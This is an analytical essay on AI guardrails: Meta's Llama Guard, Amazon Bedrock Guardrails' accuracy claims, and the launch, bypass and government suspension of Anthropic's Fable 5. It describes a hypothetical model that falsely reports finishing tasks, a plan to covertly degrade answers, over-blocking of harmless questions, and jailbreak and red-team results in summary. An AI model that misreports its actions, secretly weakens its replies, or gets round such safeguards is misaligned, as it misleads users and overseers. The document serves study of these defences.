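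Glimmer's card comes with four files to download: two versions of the language model, a file that lets it read images, and a small companion model that speeds up its answers. None of them is a guard, and the card's commands for starting the model don't add one. Developers can still find Llama Protections in the menu of Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* site, alongside the Muse models.

For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer's safety with filters on its inputs and outputs. A developer who runs Glimmer without those filters can't assume that the results apply.

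### Who is responsible for a missing guard

If the bank put Llama 4 on its website without a guard and the chatbot gave a customer harmful advice, the bank would have little claim on Meta under the Llama 4 licence. Meta supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and makes the licensee "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. The licence requires the bank to display "Built with Llama" and follow an acceptable use policy, but none of its own clauses requires a guard. Llama Guard 4 comes under the same licence, so the bank would have no stronger claim if it had installed the guard and the guard had missed the harmful advice.

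Meta would also find it hard to check whether developers follow its advice. Once someone has downloaded a Llama model, Meta can't see the model's inputs or outputs unless that person shares them. The bank, or a contractor working for it, decides where the model runs and who can read the conversations. If a contractor built the chatbot, the bank may not know that the guard is missing.

So most of the responsibility falls on the bank, which chose the model, was told in writing to add safeguards, and was able to test the result. But the licence's disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, and the customer who received the model's advice never agreed to them. Meta also remains responsible, at least morally, for what only it controls, such as how it trained the model and whether its documents describe the risks accurately.

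Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) describes Llama as part of a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". That description fits the arrangement better than the guardrail metaphor does. On a public road, the highway agency puts up the barrier, and it protects even drivers who have never thought about it. A developer who downloads Llama has to install the barrier as well as drive, and a fraudster who wants harmful answers has no reason to install it.

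### The model inside is not neutral

Meta urges developers to add guards, but by its own account it also builds safety into the Llama models themselves. It told developers in 2024 that it had "integrated model-level safety mitigations" into Llama 3.1 and was offering system-level tools as additions. For Llama 4, it attacked its own models and used what it learned to improve its "safety tuning datasets", according to the model card on ConductAtlas. Glimmer's safety evaluation covers refusals of harmful requests and measured replies to borderline ones.

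Meta relies on this training when it explains where to put the guard. A developer can have Llama Guard check the user's message, the chatbot's answer, or both. Checking the message stops a harmful request before the chatbot sees it. Checking only the answer gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely to an unsafe request, leaving the guard nothing to block. If somebody asks how to hurt himself, for example, a well-trained model may direct him to help, while an input filter would cut him off. A neutral model would not offer this advantage, since it would answer the dangerous question as readily as any other. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking messages reduced violations more than checking answers did, but it also led to more refusals.

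Inan and colleagues warn that the first Llama Guard may itself produce unethical or unsafe language if somebody uses it as a chatbot, because it had no safety training for chat. It had learned to recognise harmful text but not to avoid writing it. Llama 4 Scout and Llama Guard 4 come from the same pretrained network, and they differ so much in use largely because Meta trained Scout to converse and Llama Guard to classify.

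Journalists also use "guardrails" for the safety training inside a model. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a syndicated Financial Times report, uses the word for protections that developers built into open models and that other people have removed from thousands of copies. Removing these protections changes the model itself, whereas removing a road barrier leaves the cars unchanged. A reader who knows only the narrow sense of "guardrail" could easily think the headline was about a product like Llama Guard.

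### Harm that depends on context

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a well-trained model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Their argument offers a reason to add an outer layer.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks somebody into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may simply tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask her to click a link. All the malicious content is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal never has to show the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

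Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. In biology, most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help him would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They also say information on creating pathogens is easy to find online and the hard part is the practical work. That claim, made in 2024, becomes weaker as models get better at helping with practical work. Their point about context doesn't depend on it, because a legitimate researcher and a terrorist could still ask the same question.

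Users can misuse a model without a jailbreak by withholding relevant facts. A developer may be able to train a model to resist a trick, but training can't supply the missing facts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where people use its output to do harm. The best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

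This is a strong argument for outer layers, but it gives little support to Llama Guard, which reads the same conversation as the chatbot and so can't see the page behind the link either. A developer can add some context through the list of categories, for instance by writing stricter rules for a children's service, but could put much the same information in the chatbot's system prompt. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour are further from the model and have access to more information.

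One of these defences is to monitor accounts over time. A single request for an email means little, but hundreds from one account may reveal a fraud. Human analysts can also review the requests after an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, and suggest that anybody who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. Meta can't do this for a model running on somebody else's computer. The task falls to whichever company hosts the model, and nobody does it when a criminal runs the model at home.

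A practical advantage of a separate guard is that developers can update it without changing the chatbot. With its original categories, the first Llama Guard scored 0.837 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Inan and colleagues raised the score to 0.847 by putting OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and to 0.872 by adding descriptions and a few examples for each category. That was slightly better than OpenAI's own service, and it required no retraining. If the bank discovers a new kind of abuse, it can add a rule the same day, though it should still test the rule. To change the chatbot's refusals by training, the bank would need new training data and would have to check that the chatbot's other answers hadn't got worse.

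### Tendencies that stay with the model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some safety belongs in the model. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such material is harmful however it is used. They first made another exception for intimate images created without a person's consent, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nude images, which burdens legitimate users much less than a ban on emails would. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to other failures, such as bias and accidents.

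In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) calls for a case-by-case approach. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where it's used, and blanket statements that exclude either don't help. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than the two titles suggest.

Deception is a good example of a problem in the model itself. Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to claim that it has finished a task when it hasn't. A programmer might read that the code passed its tests when the model never ran them. A bank customer might read that the chatbot has cancelled her card when it hasn't contacted the card system. Neither user has hidden anything from the model. The consequences depend on the setting, but the tendency is in the model's parameters, so every product that uses them has it.

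Llama Guard would be unlikely to catch either statement. None of its 14 categories covers a chatbot that lies about its own actions, and "I have cancelled your card" is an acceptable sentence when it is true. The bank should add a check that compares the chatbot's claims with the card system's records, but that would protect only this service at this bank. To reduce the model's tendency to lie about its actions wherever it is used, the developer has to look for it and train it out before release. Otherwise, every company that downloads the model will have to discover the problem separately.

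## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: what a percentage claim means

Meta publishes Llama Guard's error rates and calls the model a baseline. Amazon advertises its guardrails with two percentages, "up to 88%" and "up to 99%", and says much less about the tests behind them. Bedrock Guardrails is part of Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs language models from several developers for other companies. If the bank's chatbot uses a model on Bedrock, the bank can add the guardrails to it. The bank can also use the guardrails on text from a model that runs elsewhere.

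### Six kinds of check

*Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the overview page of AWS's documentation, lists six kinds of check, and the bank chooses which to use. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service runs the chosen checks on a customer's message in parallel to save time. If one finds a violation, the customer sees a notice the bank set up in advance. The service can also check the model's answer.

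Content filters are classifiers for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (including jailbreaks). According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter rates its confidence that each message is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The bank sets a blocking threshold, called the filter strength, for each category. At low strength, the filter blocks only messages it rates harmful with high confidence. At medium strength it also blocks medium-confidence cases, and at high strength it blocks everything except messages rated "none". If the filter rates "your staff are useless" as an insult with low confidence, the message gets through unless the bank has chosen high strength.

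The bank describes each denied topic in a sentence or two, and the service blocks messages and answers about it. Amazon's example is a banking assistant that should avoid investment advice. Word filters are simpler because they look for exact words or phrases, such as profanities or a competitor's name.

The service can detect personal data in two ways, then block or mask it. A developer can write a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row, and the filter will find every match. For data with no fixed pattern, such as home addresses, Amazon relies on what it calls "probabilistic detection", which can make mistakes. Blocked text may also remain in the customer's own logs as plain text. In *Create your guardrail*, AWS tells customers to turn off one kind of logging if they don't want this.

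Grounding checks compare an answer with the passage it should be based on and with the customer's question. If the bank's document gives a fee for a replacement card and the chatbot says the card is free, the check should flag the answer. Automated Reasoning checks also look for false statements, but they use formal logic. The 99% claim is about these checks.

### From "85% more" to "88% accuracy"

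AWS gave its first figure in April 2024, when it said that the guardrails helped customers block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into some of the models on Bedrock.

That sentence has at least two readings. Suppose a model by itself refuses 20 out of 100 harmful requests. Read literally, blocking 85% more means blocking 37. This reading can't apply to a model that already refuses more than about 54 requests in 100, because 85% more than that would exceed 100. Amazon may instead have meant that the guardrails catch 85% of the 80 requests the model would have answered, for a total of 88. The journalist Anirban Ghoshal reported a third version, that the product could block "up to 85% of harmful content", with no comparison.

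By the following spring, Amazon had raised the number to 88 and dropped the comparison. AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025) lists a post of 28 March 2025 in which Amazon promises to help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content" (text and images). In another post about the same image filters, AWS wrote instead that they work "with up to 88% accuracy". In a further post, which the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE republished as *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon claims that the guardrails block "up to 88% more" harmful content, but the sentence gives no baseline.

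These are three different measurements. Recall is the share of harmful content blocked, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and "88% more" is an improvement over an unstated baseline. A single test is unlikely to produce 88% for all three except by coincidence.

AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, still had the first wording in April 2026. The page gives no test set, baseline or filter strength for the 88%, and no false-positive rate.

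The claim is also vague because it says "up to". It would be true if the filters caught 88% of violent images at the strictest setting and half as much of everything else. The result presumably varies with the category, the filter strength, the language, and whether the content is text or an image. It also varies with the version the customer chooses. In June 2025 Amazon introduced a Standard tier that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). A bank deciding whether to buy would learn more from the average or worst result than from the maximum.

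A road agency would be unlikely to buy a barrier that "stops up to 88% of vehicles". Regulators have challenged percentage claims by other AI companies.

### One million messages

Suppose the filter does catch 88% of the harmful messages that reach the bank. The bank still can't tell how well the filter will work without knowing how many messages are harmful and how many harmless ones the filter blocks by mistake. Assume the chatbot receives one million messages, 1% of them are harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

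Of the 10,000 harmful messages, the filter blocks 8,800 and misses 1,200. It also blocks 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. About 85% of the 58,300 blocked messages are therefore harmless, so most customers who see the bank's notice have done nothing wrong.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. When it is low, a small error rate on the harmless messages produces more blocks than a high success rate on the harmful ones. In general:

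share of blocked messages that are harmful = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of messages that are harmful, c is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it wrongly blocks. With c at 88% and f at 5%, one million messages give these results:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are harmful |
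|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 120 | 49,950 | 2% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test. Researchers often make half of a test set harmful so that they have enough harmful examples to measure how well a filter works, as NVIDIA's researchers did when they tested their moderation rails. A filter can look very precise on such a set and still be wrong about most of what it blocks at a bank, where few messages are harmful.

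Accuracy is an even worse guide. In the 1% case, the filter makes the right decision on 949,300 of the million messages, so it is about 95% accurate, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate.

The bank can reduce the false positives by lowering the filter's strength, but the filter will then miss more harmful messages. Suppose that at the lower setting it catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. It then misses 3,000 harmful messages, up from 1,200, and blocks 4,950 harmless ones, down from 49,500. The stricter setting therefore blocks about 25 more harmless messages for every extra harmful message it stops. If the harmful messages are insults aimed at a chatbot, hardly any bank would accept that tradeoff. If they are requests for help with making a weapon, a company may decide that the extra blocks are worth it, and Anthropic's safety margin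 is a choice of this kind.

Blocking 88% of messages also doesn't mean stopping 88% of attackers, because someone whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this, and one who keeps repeating the same idea may do worse.

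### Turning an answer into logic

Automated Reasoning checks work very differently from the filters. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The bank first uploads a document, such as its policy on replacement cards. A language model turns the document into variables and rules. For example, one variable might record whether the card was stolen, and one rule might set the replacement fee to zero if it was. Staff can then inspect the rules, in structured English if they don't read logic, and test them on sample questions.

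Later a customer writes that her card was stolen, and the chatbot tells her she won't have to pay. Three language models separately translate this exchange into a premise (the card was stolen) and a conclusion (the fee is zero). By default, the service reports that the text is ambiguous unless all three translations agree in meaning. If they agree, the service passes the translation to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The solver labels the answer "valid" if the rules and the premise force the conclusion, "invalid" if they rule it out, and "satisfiable" if they leave it open.

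The solver can find things that a language model misses. In one example from An and colleagues, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot tells her that she can't afford it. Admission costs $35.75 with the normal discount, fee and tax. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. If she buys 15 of them, her discount shrinks, yet the total falls to just under $35.34, which she can afford. Two of Anthropic's Claude models classified the chatbot's answer as valid. The solver labelled it satisfiable and showed the combination of credits and cash that would cover her admission.

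### What is 99% accurate?

When Amazon previewed Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024, it described the mathematics without giving a percentage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised tools that "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". The percentage came with general availability on 6 August 2025, when AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The longer launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), put the figure in its title, and the trade outlet Cloud Wars reported it as "99% verification accuracy", without the "up to".

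AWS repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (16 June 2026) and attributed it to "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". But a mathematical proof has no error rate. If the whole system is right up to 99% of the time, that figure must come from testing, and at least one step in the system can fail, most likely the translation into logic, which language models do.

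The launch post, the Sydney notice and the product page do not name the test. The closest published match is the test An and colleagues report. Amazon was already advertising 99% three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in November 2025, so the two figures may come from different tests.

An and colleagues started with a public set of questions about policy documents and altered some of the answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. This gave them 563 pairs of questions and answers. They ran each pair through the system three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no human had corrected. The system should have approved the answer in 1,131 of these decisions and withheld approval in 558.

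The paper's headline result is 99.4% "soundness", meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Of the system's 1,689 decisions, 10 (0.6%) were wrong approvals.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers wrongly approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| The same, with one translation instead of three | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
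| Three language-model judges that must all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT, a consistency test | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is a calculation, not a method they tried. It shows that a system can raise its soundness score by approving fewer answers, a weakness An and colleagues acknowledge. Amazon's system approved only 15% of the correct answers. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

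In this test, the system recognised 15 out of every 100 correct answers, whereas a buyer who reads "99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" would probably expect it to recognise 99.

The system approved 179 answers and 10 of them were wrong, an error rate of 5.6%. The 99.4% figure is therefore not the probability that an approved answer is right. The single language-model judge approved 671 answers, with an error rate of 7.3%. The logical method's approvals were somewhat more reliable, but most of its lead in soundness came from approving far fewer answers.

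Amazon has a reasonable defence of this caution. If a chatbot wrongly tells customers they qualify for a 0% loan, the bank may face thousands of complaints, whereas an answer the system doesn't approve can go to a member of staff. The chatbot can also use the solver's explanation to rewrite the answer. In a trial with policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, the same system gave the feedback and assessed the results, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

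Human review of the rules also helps. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from an airline's refund policy. On 62 test items, the share of correct answers the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because there were only 18 items the system should not have approved. Zero mistakes in 18 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 15% on such items. The researchers had also used about two thirds of the test items while correcting the rules.

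### "Provably truthful"

AWS's product page claims that these checks "deliver provably truthful responses". *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, in the AWS documentation, makes the narrower claim that they help a model produce text provably consistent with the customer's policy. If the bank has raised its replacement fee but not updated the policy document, the service can prove that an answer giving the old fee is consistent with the policy, even though the answer is wrong.

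A "valid" result shows consistency with the policy only for the parts of a statement that the policy's variables capture. Amazon gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. It could also approve a false card-theft claim, because it checks what follows from the claim and cannot investigate the theft.

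The documentation lists several other limits. The checks work only in US English, and they can't process an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. They don't detect attacks or check anything outside the policy, so the bank needs other filters for both. Although they are sold as a guardrail, they never block an answer. They return a finding, and the bank's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer a question. If the developer writes no code to act on the findings, the checks won't change what the customer sees.

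Amazon did include one of these cautions in an announcement a week after the Sydney notice. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) stated that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined". On the overview page, Amazon also advises customers to benchmark different configurations for their own use, which suggests that 88% and 99% are not fixed properties of the product.

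A statement that has been proved correct can also leave a customer with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people regularly draw conclusions that a sentence doesn't logically support. Suppose every premium customer gets free replacement cards, and the chatbot says that some premium customers do. The solver would accept this, because "some" is true whenever "all" is, but the customer would naturally conclude that other premium customers have to pay. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misleading statements, since the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

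### Bedrock beside its competitors

A bank can't learn from Amazon's pages whether a competitor's product would do better, and outside comparisons are hard to interpret. The most detailed is by Kumar and colleagues, whose employer, Enkrypt AI, sells one of the products they tested.

They tested each product on ten collections of prompts. Five contained attacks, including ordinary harmful requests, disguised ones, and very long prompts with the harmful part buried inside. The other five tested whether the product lets legitimate requests through. Some held everyday requests, and others held harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as medical or legal ones. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when a product sorts every message correctly. The table gives simple averages of their published scores.

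| Product | Five attack sets, average | Five harmless sets, average | Lowest score on a harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Azure hardly ever blocked a harmless prompt but recognised almost none of the attacks in two of the collections, while Bedrock was good at recognising attacks but also blocked many harmless prompts. Bedrock's score of 0.11 came from a popular public collection of ChatGPT prompts. If every prompt in the collection counts as harmless, that score means Bedrock let through only about 6% of them. Many of the prompts ask the model to play a role, as many jailbreaks do, which may be why Bedrock blocked them. It scored 0.98 on everyday requests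 from another collection, so a bank might never see the problem or might see it constantly, depending on what its customers write.

The scores support a weaker conclusion than the one Kumar and colleagues draw, which is that no guardrail can keep risk, lost usefulness and inconvenience all at a minimum. Moving a single classifier's threshold does trade misses for false positives, but a better classifier can reduce both. By these figures, Enkrypt AI's product beat Guardrails AI's on both attacks and harmless prompts. Guardrails can also add delay. When Kumar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reason step by step about each prompt, it scored well on most of the attacks but took about eight seconds per prompt, compared with a fifth of a second for Bedrock.

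Enkrypt AI's strong result needs independent confirmation. Its staff chose the test collections and assembled two of the attack sets, including the one on which their product scored a perfect 1.000. Their description of the method omits the filter strengths they used for Bedrock, and a different setting could have changed both of Bedrock's averages. They also published before Amazon introduced the Standard tier.

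*Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guardrails against written policies and regulations, which is harder than recognising obviously harmful requests. On its questions and conversations about the EU's AI Act, Bedrock had an average F1 score of 0.28, Meta's Llama Guard 2 reached 0.48, and Azure scored almost zero. Scores are low partly because the guardrails don't cover everything in the Act. For example, the Act prohibits some kinds of social scoring, which none of Bedrock's six content categories mentions, though a customer could add it as a denied topic. The test divides the Act into 27 categories, and Bedrock's scores for them range from 0 to 0.655, so a seller could truthfully advertise "up to 0.655" despite the average of 0.28.

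## Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two products

Amazon's customers decide whether to add Bedrock Guardrails to a model. In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar decision for its customers when it released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and anyone can buy it. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic has approved can use it. The US government learned of a way round Fable's safeguards and, three days after the launch, barred foreign nationals from using either product.

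### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Mythos is the company's name for its most capable class of models. In April it had given the first Mythos model only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because a model that finds software flaws well is also useful for attacking software. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic executive Dianne Na Penn, who attributed the move to general release to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

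The test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the models, explain the earlier caution. One test used a stripped-down part of the Firefox browser with known crashes. Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials. Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's best generally available model, did so in 8.8%.

The new guardrails are mainly classifiers. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. For most people this is better than a refusal, since Opus 4.8 is also a capable model.

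In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback is automatic. When a company's software uses Fable 5 through the programming interface, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason instead, and the company's developers have to switch on a fallback or write one. A bank that had read only the launch post might not learn this until its software stopped working halfway through a job.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show who is affected, and Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to hand over most biology and chemistry requests. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of those sessions but no others triggered a fallback, the average would be 4% even though Fable 5 would be useless to biologists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the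 question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch.

### Which model the testers attacked

Anthropic also reported that participants in a bug bounty, a competition that pays people for finding weaknesses, had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all of the tasks that the safeguards should stop, while a task-specific one unblocks a single task.

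According to the system card, the 1,000-hour figure comes from a public competition on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, though most readers would assume that people had attacked Fable 5 itself. Contestants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and found two task-specific jailbreaks. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

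The substitution is reasonable, since both set-ups used the same classifier. The competition rules matter more, because contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation when a classifier blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and it had up to 400 turns for each of a set of short hacking tasks. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This large improvement is more informative than a count of hours.

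The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to bypass Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a cyberattack, but not reliably a whole one. AISI called the results interim and warned against using the time taken to judge how strong the safeguards were. In the launch post, Anthropic said only that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

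Anthropic warned customers that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It says it aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before they are widely used, and it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help it do so. In the system card, Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

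Manufacturers of burglar-resistant safes similarly describe a safe's strength as the time it holds out against someone with tools. A safe is a better comparison than a crash barrier because someone is trying to break in, and someone else has to respond before the break-in succeeds. But a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, whereas a person who finds a jailbreak can post it online for everyone to use.

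### Worse answers without notice

Anthropic also worried that Fable 5 might help other companies build powerful models without taking comparable precautions, so it limited the model's usefulness for that work. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

There would be no fallback. Anthropic listed three methods it might use instead: changing the user's prompt before the model read it, applying steering vectors (which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training. All three would let the request through but weaken the model's answers on certain topics, with no sign to the user that anything was wrong.

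Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the plan still drew fierce criticism. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "appalling" and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, calling it "shockingly hostile". Some critics feared that academics could no longer test the model fairly. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

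One argument for secrecy is security, since attackers who can see that they were blocked know to try different wording. But honest researchers whose work the system flags by mistake get no warning either. The small percentage wouldn't have helped customers much, because someone who got a disappointing answer about machine learning couldn't tell whether it was among the 0.03%.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It replaced the hidden measures with the same visible fallback it used for biology and cybersecurity, and revised the system card.

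### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including Anthropic's foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

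Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the cause was a single narrow jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

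Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had already returned to a set of US organisations after the government's approval on 26 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

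Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This claim is narrower than Amazon's "up to 88%" because it concerns one known method of attack, which also makes it more useful. Customers can't infer from it how well the classifier will block new methods. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

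### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic has a good argument that an attacker who used Amazon's method would have gained nothing that was hard to get elsewhere. It gave the same work to weaker models, and several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled models over findings of this size, every leading company would have to stop releasing models.

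The same evidence makes the repair look less impressive. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could already find those vulnerabilities, so the user may get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it.

The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the vulnerability finding. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list that divides cybersecurity work into four classes:

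- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which offer far more to attackers than to defenders
- high-risk dual use, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign use, such as debugging

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the first two classes of task entirely for now. Developing exploits belongs to the second, so the classifiers should have stopped the one demonstration, even though it gave an attacker little. A small breach can also lead to a larger one, as AISI's testers found when they turned answers to single questions into steps of an attack within about two days.

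In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, writes that "this is not an Anthropic problem, it's a Generative AI problem". He and Katie Conrad argued in January 2024 that virtually every guardrail has to avoid being too restrictive or too permissive, and that none had succeeded. He still thinks so, because systems that predict the next piece of text "simply aren't built for safety". He sees the choice as either curtailing language models until somebody finds a better technology or living with the consequences.

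The events of June fit his description rather well. Within four days of its launch, Fable 5 had balked at a question about protein and had let through work that alarmed the government. Anthropic doesn't dispute the general point either, since it suspects that no company can currently make a model that fully resists jailbreaks. (Whether a perfect guardrail is possible even in principle is a question for mathematics.)

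Marcus's conclusion is more doubtful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an earlier test in which attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its built-in safety training, and 4.4% of the time after Anthropic added classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. A reduction of that size in successful attacks would be worth having even if some jailbreaks always remain. Whether it is enough depends on how much damage the remaining jailbreaks can do, and people disagree about that for Mythos-class models.

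### A margin in place of a rail

Anthropic explained why it thought Amazon's bypass was minor with diagrams that replace the guardrail with a different spatial image. Each row arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and a boundary marks where the classifier starts to block. The boundary is some way into the harmless part. Anthropic calls the requests between the boundary and the suspicious ones the safety margin. These requests are probably fine, but the classifier blocks them on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

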